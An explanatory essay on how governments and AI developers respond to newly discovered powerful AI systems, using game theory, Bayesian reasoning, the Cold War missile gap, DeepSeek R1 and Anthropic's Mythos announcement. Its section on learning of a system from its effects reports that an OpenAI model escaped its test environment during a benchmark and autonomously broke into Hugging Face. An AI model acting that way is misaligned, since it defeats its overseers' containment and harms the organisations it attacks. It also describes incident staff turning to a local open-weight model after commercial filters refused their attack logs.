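# How rival developers and states respond to a powerful unknown AI system

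## What counts as discovering an unknown AI system

An AI system is unknown when a company or government has just learned of it and is uncertain about its maker, capability, purpose or lead over others. Such discoveries have become fairly frequent. During 2026, software developers found strong models online with no maker's name on them, and one company found out that AI agents had broken into its computers before it knew whose they were. Whoever makes such a discovery has to act on little evidence, and the choice affects others. If a government speeds up its own programme because a rival may be ahead, it gives the rival a reason to speed up too.

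An AI system is "unknown" relative to a particular observer, since the engineers who trained it may know it well while a ministry in another country has heard only a rumour. A discovery requires real evidence that the system exists, some reason to think it may outperform the observer's own best system, and at least one open question that affects how the observer should respond. A routine upgrade from a familiar company, publicly available at release, hardly qualifies, although even then nobody knows how long the company will stay ahead.

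### How developers build, release and test a model

The systems discussed here are general-purpose models, which can write text, produce computer code and do many other tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. A developer sets up a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units, and feeds it very large amounts of data. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are called weights, and the finished set is, for practical purposes, the model. Developers then refine it for particular uses and can let it use more computing power on each answer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations work at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable systems at a given date. An organisation's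 lag is the time by which its best system trails another's.

Developers decide separately whether and how to release a trained model. They can keep it for internal use, offer it as a service or publish the weights. With a service, users send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers, while the provider keeps the weights and can record or refuse requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and examine it. The developer can't recall it afterwards, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

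The difference has practical consequences, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, found when it investigated a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial services, whose safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. A determined rival can still learn a good deal through service access by training a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that American agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of doing this aggressively and without permission, and that Beijing rejected the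 charge.

Developers mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure what a model can do. A model can score well on one benchmark and only moderately on another. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, solved 91.72% of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 42.3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model completed 34.5% of tasks on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, between two models from the American company Anthropic that completed 29.5% and 39.5%. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice.

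### Four separate unknowns

Who made the system, what it can do, what it is for and how long its lead will last are separate questions, and answering one may leave the others open.

People can test what an AI system does without knowing who made it. When a model called Ox Alpha appeared online in August 2026, anyone could try it, but testers disagreed over whether it came from Z.ai or from the phone and car maker Xiaomi. SiliconANGLE reported that one tester found it matched GLM-5.3 on six of nine technical traits but cautioned that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity".

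The reverse happens when a known company announces a model that outsiders cannot use. They know who made it and what the company claims about it, but they cannot check those claims.

Outsiders can know who made an AI system and what it can do without knowing what it is used for. Every American intelligence agency widely uses commercial models from the leading American companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. A foreign government can test the public versions, but it can't see what the agencies use theirs for. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and models involved in their diplomatic, intelligence and security work.

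How long a lead will last can be uncertain even when everything else is clear. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July 2026. The Korea Times noted that it had fallen to ninth by September because other companies had released newer models.

More investigation helps with some of these questions more than with others. Risk analysts distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) applies this distinction to the detection of secret weapons programmes. Somebody already knows who made the system, so a spy or a careful test might reveal the maker's identity. Because of the evaluation gap, even the maker does not fully know the system's capabilities. The length of a lead depends on research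 that has not yet succeeded or failed, so spying on the leader cannot settle it.

### How a rival learns of a system

The simplest way for rivals to discover an unknown system is through its public release. They can test it immediately, but it can still surprise them, as DeepSeek's R1 did in January 2025.

Outsiders learn much less when a developer announces a model without giving them access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected customers, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. The model's existence was already public because a draft announcement had been found in an unsecured data store twelve days earlier, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.

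Espionage deliberately seeks the information that a leak reveals by accident. Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to monitor than those it has released, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers monitoring them by breaking into the developer's computers or through human sources such as spies and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, which might show that an organisation is renting AI chips or hiring. Such evidence indicates that a project exists and perhaps how large it is, but it is little help in judging how good the resulting model is.

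In an anonymous release, a company lets people use a model without saying whose it is. Ox Alpha was released this way on 20 August 2026 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) attributed it to a third party who had chosen to remain anonymous. Six days later, Z.ai identified it as GLM-5.3-Flash and opened it to outside inspection, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). Observers could then examine its design directly instead of guessing from its answers. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* listed its layers by type and identified design features in the style of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models. ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba have also launched models this year without at first claiming them, according to Bloomberg's *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers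 with free access*, possibly to experiment more freely. Baptista (2026), in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, mentions unbiased feedback as another motive in connection with Hunter Alpha, which The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* later traced to Xiaomi.

Finally, an actor may see only a system's effects. Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but not which model drove the agents or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. It turned out to be an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark, and no human had directed the attack, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). An observer who had inferred from the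 damage that a hostile government was responsible would have been wrong about both the maker and the purpose.

### The actors and what each can observe

Developers are best placed to judge a model they can run, because they have built similar ones. They also see how customers use their services. Nolan recounts, for instance, that Anthropic discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into roughly 30 organisations. But developers can't readily see a rival's unreleased work.

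Leading states, mainly the United States and China, have intelligence services that can look for unknown AI systems, and authority over developers in their own territory. In 2026, American intelligence agencies and Anthropic tested a Mythos model together, and an official said it found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. Few foreign governments could have learned this first-hand.

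States without a frontier developer depend on what others release and can lose access abruptly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by switching them off for all customers. The government later partly lifted the restriction for a limited circle of American partners, according to TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"*. Open-weight models are more dependable for such states, since nobody can withdraw a copy they already hold.

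Some evidence is public. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It traced 15.7 million chips, or about 78%, to the companies that own them. Outsiders therefore know much more about who owns the chips than about where they are, and they cannot tell from ownership or location what the chips are computing.

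### Games and equilibria

Because each actor's best choice depends on what the others do, researchers often describe these situations with game theory. A model lists the players, their choices, what each player knows, and each player's payoff, a number for how good each combination of choices is for that player. Suppose that developers A and B each decide whether to race, which means developing at full speed, or to pace, which means advancing the frontier only as fast as safety work. The payoffs here are only illustrative.

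| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria. If both developers pace, a developer that switched to racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, a developer that switched to pacing would lower its payoff from 2 to 0.

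Which of the two they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing then brings A an average of 4*p*, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pace, A will race, even though it would prefer that both pace.

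The result also depends on the payoffs. If a developer that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium, and both get 2 when they could have had 4.

An unknown system makes such calculations harder, because A may not know how capable B is. In models of AI races, information is private if each side knows only its own capability, and public if each side knows both. When information is private, a player's strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to each level of capability it might have. In equilibrium, neither side could do better on average by changing only its own rule. The equilibrium depends on the payoffs and beliefs the modeller assumes, so it predicts behaviour only as well as those assumptions fit the real actors.

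### The possible responses

An actor that has discovered an unknown system can compare it with its own by giving both the same tasks or looking at other measures of strength. It can analyse the system more deeply, rely on independent evaluation (testing by someone other than the developer), or wait for better evidence. It can speed up its own development, possibly doing less safety work as a result. It can try to deny the rival chips, data or access to models, or even resort to sabotage and attack. Or it can cooperate with the rival by sharing information or agreeing on limits.

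A government can combine most of these responses. It can test a released model while its own developers speed up and its diplomats propose talks, though the rival may then doubt that the talks are sincere. Waiting can go along with analysis but is of little use without it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

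The sequence of steps matters because some are much harder to undo than others. An actor can repeat a comparison next month with better tests, but it can't take back an attack on a data centre, and a rival that has suffered one is unlikely to open its models to inspection afterwards. Milder steps can also interfere with each other. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced systems for government vetting before release. The directive against Anthropic followed ten days later, and other developers could reasonably have wondered what volunteering would expose them to.

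## What a rival can infer from a first sighting

Before choosing among these responses, a rival has to decide what its first evidence of the unknown system means. It can infer that building such a system is probably feasible for others, since one developer has already done it. It can also infer that somebody else got there first. The same announcement can therefore encourage a rival's researchers and alarm its leaders.

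### Feasibility news and position news

In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model a research contest in which two competitors must complete Stage A and then Stage B, without knowing whether Stage A is possible. Progress depends partly on luck, so a competitor that has made no progress can't tell whether it has been unlucky or is attempting the impossible. If it learns that its rival has completed Stage A, it has more reason to keep working because the stage is possible, but also less because the rival is now more likely to win. Bimpikis and colleagues call these the encouragement effect and the competition effect.

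The balance between them depends on how doubtful the goal was beforehand. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, give a formula for that doubt. Let α be the initial belief that a breakthrough is possible, and H the yearly rate at which each of two firms would achieve it if it were. If both firms would announce a success at once, the belief after *t* years of silence is

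α e^(−2Ht) / (α e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

The exponent contains a 2 because both firms have been trying and failing. If α is 50% and H is 0.5 (an average wait of two years for each firm), the belief falls to 27% after one year and 12% after two. An announcement by either firm raises it to 100%.

Suppose a finished project is worth 100 and two equally good firms have each spent a year on it without success. With a 27% chance that the project is possible and an even chance of winning if it is, each firm can expect to gain about 13 by continuing. One of them then announces the breakthrough. If the other thinks it has a 30% chance of overtaking, its expected gain rises to 30, so it has more reason to continue than before. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, its expected gain falls to 10 and it might stop. A firm that had never doubted the project was possible would have started with an expected gain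 of 50, so the announcement would have discouraged it in both cases.

Few AI developers in 2026 doubt that somebody can build a stronger model than today's. They are less sure how little it would cost, which chips it would take and how small a team could do it, and they can still learn a good deal about these from a sighting. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), a study of competing explorers, found that seeing a rival's discovery encouraged people to explore more intensively, although at least one of the related effects was not statistically significant. The study also notes that researchers often hide their failures to protect their reputations. Rivals therefore see a disproportionate share of one another's successes.

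A government that expects a rival to use its lead against it has more to lose by giving up than a competitor in a contest model, who is usually assumed to lose only the prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, note that an actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so increase the risk of a disaster, whereas one that learns it is far behind may concede. They illustrate the effect of uncertainty with the American atomic bomb project, which put speed ahead of safety partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

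### Updating on an announcement and a test

How strongly an actor should react to either kind of news depends on how likely the sighting is to be genuine. The actor can calculate that likelihood with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a ministry hears rumours that a foreign laboratory has made a breakthrough, and knows from experience that only 10% of such rumours are true. Laboratories with a real breakthrough announce it 90% of the time. Laboratories without one announce one 30% of the time, because they are bluffing or have misjudged their own results. The ministry then arranges a test that real systems pass 80% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. These rates give the following results for 1,000 such rumours.

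| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rumours | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Followed by an announcement | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Announced, and passed the test | 72 | 27 | 73% |

After the announcement, the ministry should put the probability of a breakthrough at 90/360, or 25%. Nearly all real breakthroughs lead to announcements, but false rumours are so much more common that they still produce three quarters of the announcements. A passed test would raise the probability to 72/99, or about 73%. A failed test would lower it to 18/261, or about 7%, which is below the ministry's estimate before the announcement.

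The same calculation is quicker in odds. The ministry starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the breakthrough is real. A laboratory with a breakthrough is three times as likely to make an announcement as one without (90% against 30%), so the odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. A real system is eight times as likely to pass the test as a false one (80% against 10%), so a pass raises the odds to 8 to 3. Passing the test changes the odds more than the announcement does because false systems seldom pass.

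These multipliers depend on who produced the evidence. If the laboratory chose the test itself and false systems could pass it 40% of the time, a pass would only double the odds, and the ministry would end at 40% instead of 73%. If every laboratory announced breakthroughs 90% of the time, whether or not it had made any, the announcement would not be evidence and the ministry should stay at 10%. Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers carry the same announcement and the ministry treats them as separate sources, it will multiply the odds by three twice and reach 50% instead of 25%.

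The absence of an announcement is also evidence. In the example, a ministry that hears nothing should lower its estimate from 10% to 10/640, or less than 2%. But if half of the laboratories with real breakthroughs kept quiet about them, the estimate should fall only to 50/680, or about 7%. An observer therefore needs some idea of when owners reveal what they have.

### Why owners reveal or hide what they have

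Much of the theory comes from research on military secrets. The political scientists Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine "clandestine capabilities", which may stop working once an adversary learns about them. For example, an enemy that learns of a method of disabling its missiles through a software flaw can repair the flaw, whereas a new tank still works when the enemy knows it exists. Green and Long describe a dilemma in which an owner that reveals such a capability may lose the advantage, but one that hides it can't use it to deter an adversary, because the adversary doesn't know the true balance of power.

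In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security interview, Long said that whether a state reveals or conceals a capability depends mainly on whether it has other ways of doing the same thing and how easily the adversary can fix the weakness the capability exploits. States can more safely reveal a capability if they have substitutes for it and the fix would be slow. They have most reason to hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

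During the Cold War, the United States first concealed and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s it kept the ability secret because it had few other ways to get warning of a major war and expected the Soviet Union to adapt quickly if it found out. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy moved its submarines closer to home and armed them with longer-range missiles. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of the ability and was confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines. American admirals then spoke openly about it in Congress to persuade Moscow that it could not win the competition.

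Owners can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, describe how the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real but fed it misleading technical details. Holmes (2020), reviewing their later article in *Article Review 145*, stresses prestige: allies tend to side with likely winners, so a state may display its strength to attract or keep partners. He also warns that visible hardware can mislead. Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennae on deck and looked more formidable than American ships, which kept superior equipment inside the hull. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, considers the further motive of making competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand.

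AI developers face a similar choice. A benchmark score does little to help rivals copy a model, but access to the model lets them distill it, and published weights let anyone study it directly. Developers can gain customers, investors and recruits by revealing a strong system, but they may avoid regulation, protect their methods or delay a rival's response by keeping it quiet. A developer that announces results but restricts access gets some of the prestige with less risk of imitation, much as the United States did with stealth.

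A developer's released products are an unreliable guide to what it has, because there is a deployment lag between having a capability internally and showing it in a released system. An outsider who judged Anthropic by its public models just before the Mythos leak would have underestimated the company. The official announcement came twelve days after the leak, so the lag was at least that long. It may have been longer, since Anthropic must have finished much of the training before the leak. A single case can't establish what is typical. Z.ai made the opposite choice with Ox Alpha, letting people test the model and hiding only its name.

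Silence is weaker evidence of failure late in the race than early on. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that achieves the first breakthrough early discloses it and collects the reward, because its rival will probably stay in the race anyway. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, hoping that the rival will soon give up. In the earlier example, belief fell to 12% after two years. If firms disclose successes only in the first year, and the second stage takes four years on average, belief falls only to about 17%, because a silent rival may have succeeded in the second year and be working on the next stage. The model assumes that rivals cannot see each other leave and that both can immediately use a disclosed solution, so disclosure in the model is closer to publishing open weights than to announcing a restricted model.

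### The missile gap

The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 shows what can happen when the announcement is largely a bluff. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter released in 2011, traces the controversy to August 1957, when the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The first Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. On 5 February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. The Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

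Khrushchev's claim deserved little weight, because he had good reason to make it whether or not it was true. Missile tests were harder to fake. An expert panel advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August it had counted only 15. The panel concluded the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. Both the panel and the intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile under test, the SS-6. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller one.

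The agencies' projections of early 1960 look as follows beside the actual number of launchers, which analysts established later in the 1960s.

| Launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' joint projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force projection | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

In April 1960, a working group that had examined about 95 suspected Soviet sites could not conclusively identify one operational ICBM outside the test range. The Air Force inferred that American intelligence was overlooking missiles. CIA analysts were puzzled, because they calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and ought to leave obvious traces. But U-2 spy planes had not covered large areas of the country, and the flights stopped after the Soviet Union shot one down on 1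 May 1960. That August, the Army and Navy expected the Soviet force to reach 200 missiles by mid-1963, while the CIA's director expected 400 and the Air Force expected 700. Parkinson and Potter observe that the agencies' many dissenting footnotes suited the short-term interests of the individual services.

Arithmetic shows why more coverage settled the matter. If ten launch complexes were spread evenly over the likely areas, and each was easy to recognise in a photograph, cameras covering a tenth of those areas would miss all ten about 35% of the time, so finding nothing would prove little. Cameras covering half the areas would miss all ten only about 0.1% of the time.

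The first American spy satellite to return usable photographs flew in August 1960. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, described the missile gap as a hoax, and that summer's photographs showed two ICBM complexes. In June the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 operational launchers. A September memorandum published by the U.S. State Department called that figure "probably too high". Later that month *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be.

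Even the new figure was well above the four launchers that existed in mid-1961. But the new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250. The agencies also recognised that the Soviet boasts rested on a large missile force, though most of it could not reach the United States. It included some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

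John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961, six months before US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missiles, he asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and greater capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Both programmes dated from the Eisenhower years and had other justifications, but the Soviet bluff helped make the case for a larger American force, which the Soviet Union then had to compete with.

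### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 was a real system that anyone could examine. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released it as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 already did, and in DeepSeek's own tests it roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. It was strong evidence of what was feasible, since a fairly small company had built it with H800 chips, a reduced version that Nvidia made for China under American export controls. It was weaker evidence of a change in who was ahead, because DeepSeek had caught up with, but not overtaken, a model that OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier.

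Much of the reaction concerned a training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek had published this figure in December 2024, in its technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covered the final training of V3 but, as the report stated, not earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the cost of this last step at $294,000 in a paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. People who compared $5.6 million with an American company's total spending were therefore comparing one training run with an entire research programme.

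Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. The cost figure had been public for a month, so the fall reflected sudden attention to DeepSeek more than new information about its spending. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a supporter of export controls, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost but nowhere near as low as people had suggested. He thought the existing trend in costs would have predicted roughly this result.

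The fear about chip demand proved wrong. Developers spent the savings on larger and more heavily used models, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The belief that Chinese developers could stay close to the frontier looks more accurate, since Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July 2026. The dispute over distillation is unresolved. DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained some text those models had written. Publishing the weights let outsiders test what R1 could do, but not determine where all its abilities came from.

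## How an actor's aims change its reading of the same system

Anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, yet investors, officials and rival developers drew very different conclusions from it. Some had misread the training cost. But actors who weigh the same evidence correctly can still disagree about what to do, because they want different things and have different amounts to lose.

### When it pays to act at once

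Suppose an actor must either respond now or not respond at all. Let *p* be the probability that the unknown system is what it seems, B the loss that the response would avert if it is, and C the cost of the response. On average, responding averts a loss of *p*B, so the actor should act if

*p*B > C

Dividing by B gives *p* > C/B. The actor's threshold is therefore C/B, and the response is worthwhile when the probability *p* is above it.

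In the earlier example, the ministry put the probability of a real breakthrough at 25% after the foreign laboratory's announcement. Suppose three actors accept that figure, and each considers an emergency programme to build a similar system, which would cost 50 units. A government that wants to dominate its rivals would lose 500 units by falling behind. A company would lose customers worth 250 units. A government that mainly wants such systems to be safe, and cares less about who builds them, would lose 100 units. The table shows each actor's expected gain from acting at 25%, and at the ministry's later estimates of 7% after a failed test and 73% after a passed one.

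| | C/B | Gain at 7% | Gain at 25% | Gain at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government seeking dominance | 0.1 | −15 | 75 | 315 |
| Company seeking profit | 0.2 | −32.5 | 12.5 | 132.5 |
| Government seeking safety | 0.5 | −43 | −25 | 23 |

At a probability of 25%, the dominance-seeking government and the company should start the programme and the safety-minded government should not. They would still disagree even if they shared all their intelligence. A test would make them agree only if it moved the probability below 10%, where none of them should act, or above 50%, where all of them should. Race models represent part of this difference as enmity, which is how much worse off an actor is if its rival wins safely than if the actor itself does.

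The rule assumes that the response averts the whole loss. If the emergency programme had only an even chance of catching up, the company's threshold would double to 40%, and it should no longer act at 25%. The safety-minded government might add the risk of accidents from hurried work to C, which would raise its threshold further. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which actors often have.

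### What different actors want to know

An actor's aims also affect what it means for the system to be "what it seems." An actor that wants security asks whether anybody could use the system against it. It may worry about a capability even if the present owner is friendly, because the owner could change its mind or a thief could copy the model. Some of its possible responses, such as repairing its own software, take little effort, so it can sensibly act even when the threat is unlikely.

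For an actor that wants dominance, a rival's better system is a loss even if it is harmless. A company that wants profit needs to know whether the owner will sell the system, to whom and at what price, since an unreleased model takes few customers. People concerned with safety ask whether the developer can control the system and whether other developers will neglect safety to catch up. A country without a frontier developer wants to know whether it will have access to the system and who could take that access away.

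Actors with different aims can reasonably draw different probabilities from the same evidence, as well as set different thresholds for acting on it. A demonstration that a model finds software flaws may convince a security agency that the threat is real but leave a competitor's sales director unsure whether many customers would pay for that ability.

Outsiders find it especially hard to tell whether a state's aim is security or dominance. A state may seek a lead because it wants to control others or because it believes only a lead will keep it safe, and it will build much the same things in either case.

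### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two models of how states react to each other's military buildups.

In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness. If the defending state makes concessions, the rival expects more and keeps pushing, perhaps until it misjudges how far it can go and starts a war. The usual example is the British and French concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. The defender should build up its strength and show that it is willing to use it.

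In the spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but the weapons that protect one can threaten the other. When one arms, the other feels less secure and arms too. The first state knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes its rival knows this as well, so it takes the rival's buildup as a sign of aggression and arms further. People often explain the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. Under this model, the state should show restraint and try to reassure its rival.

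The models imply opposite responses to the same buildup, and each response does harm if the state has misjudged its rival. Threats make a frightened rival more afraid, and concessions encourage an aggressive one. Jervis thought much of the Cold War argument between supporters of the two models was really about what the Soviet Union wanted.

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on that judgement. Its numbers are illustrative losses to a state that has just seen its rival build up.

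| | Rival wants security | Rival wants dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Build up in return | 4 | 4 |
| Reassure | 0 | 10 |

The state loses 4 by building up, whether it enters a race that neither side wanted or holds off an aggressor. If *q* is the probability that the rival wants dominance, the state loses 10*q* on average by reassuring the rival, so it should build up if *q* is above 40%. This is the earlier rule with C = 4 and B = 10, but the probability is now about the rival's aims instead of its capability.

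AI systems make the judgement harder because the same model can be used for both attack and defence. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software has done most of the work needed to fix it and a good part of what is needed to steal from the bank.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance.

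The company described three cases. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

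Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

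Outsiders could check part of this. The maintainers of the three programs had already repaired the flaws, so other specialists could study them. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are strings of characters computed from the details. These would later let people confirm that the company had not changed its account. But outsiders could not run the model, count its failures or see how much human effort went into choosing the examples.

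The announcement gave readers reason to attribute several aims to Anthropic. The company wrote about protecting the world's software and needing better safeguards before a wider release. It also set a price and argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

### Respect, suspicion and alarm in China

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but Chinese programmers use them widely. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary from the days after the announcement, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect and says few people loudly doubted the company's claims. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the restricted release, arguing that Anthropic had to disclose the threat so that people would prepare for it, but that releasing the model could have caused a disaster.

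A cybersecurity researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought Mythos's main effect would be to let people with little skill carry out attacks. He said, admittedly exaggerating, that half his profession might as well jump into a river. He also approved of letting large companies examine their own systems first.

Founder Park, GeekPark's publication for entrepreneurs, took a more commercial view. It imagined Anthropic warning companies that hostile states were only six months to a year behind, then charging those companies for a place in the queue for protection, and compared this to collecting protection money. It also argued that if leading developers stopped selling their best models to the public, trailing developers could no longer distill these models or easily find out how they worked. Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, thought the restricted release reflected both real concern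 about safety and Anthropic's power to set prices.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC were more worried about exclusion. They wrote that American companies in Project Glasswing could find and fix flaws quickly, while Chinese companies had to search for the same flaws on their own. Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices use much of the open-source software in which Mythos had found vulnerabilities. They can install published fixes like anyone else, but they learn about the flaws later than the project's partners and can't use Mythos to examine software that only they run.

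The commentators ChinaTalk selected mostly accepted the same claims about the model but disagreed about what those claims meant for founders, security staff and Chinese industry. The selection is too small to show how common each view was.

### What Chinese officials think

The evidence about the Chinese government is thinner. In *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation ChinaTalk published in May, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said he had heard conflicting accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. Some said officials regarded Mythos as another familiar kind of cyber threat, while others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it.

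By August the reports were more alarming. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cited unnamed sources familiar with the matter, who said officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The sources said Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was preparing possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington acted against Chinese developers.

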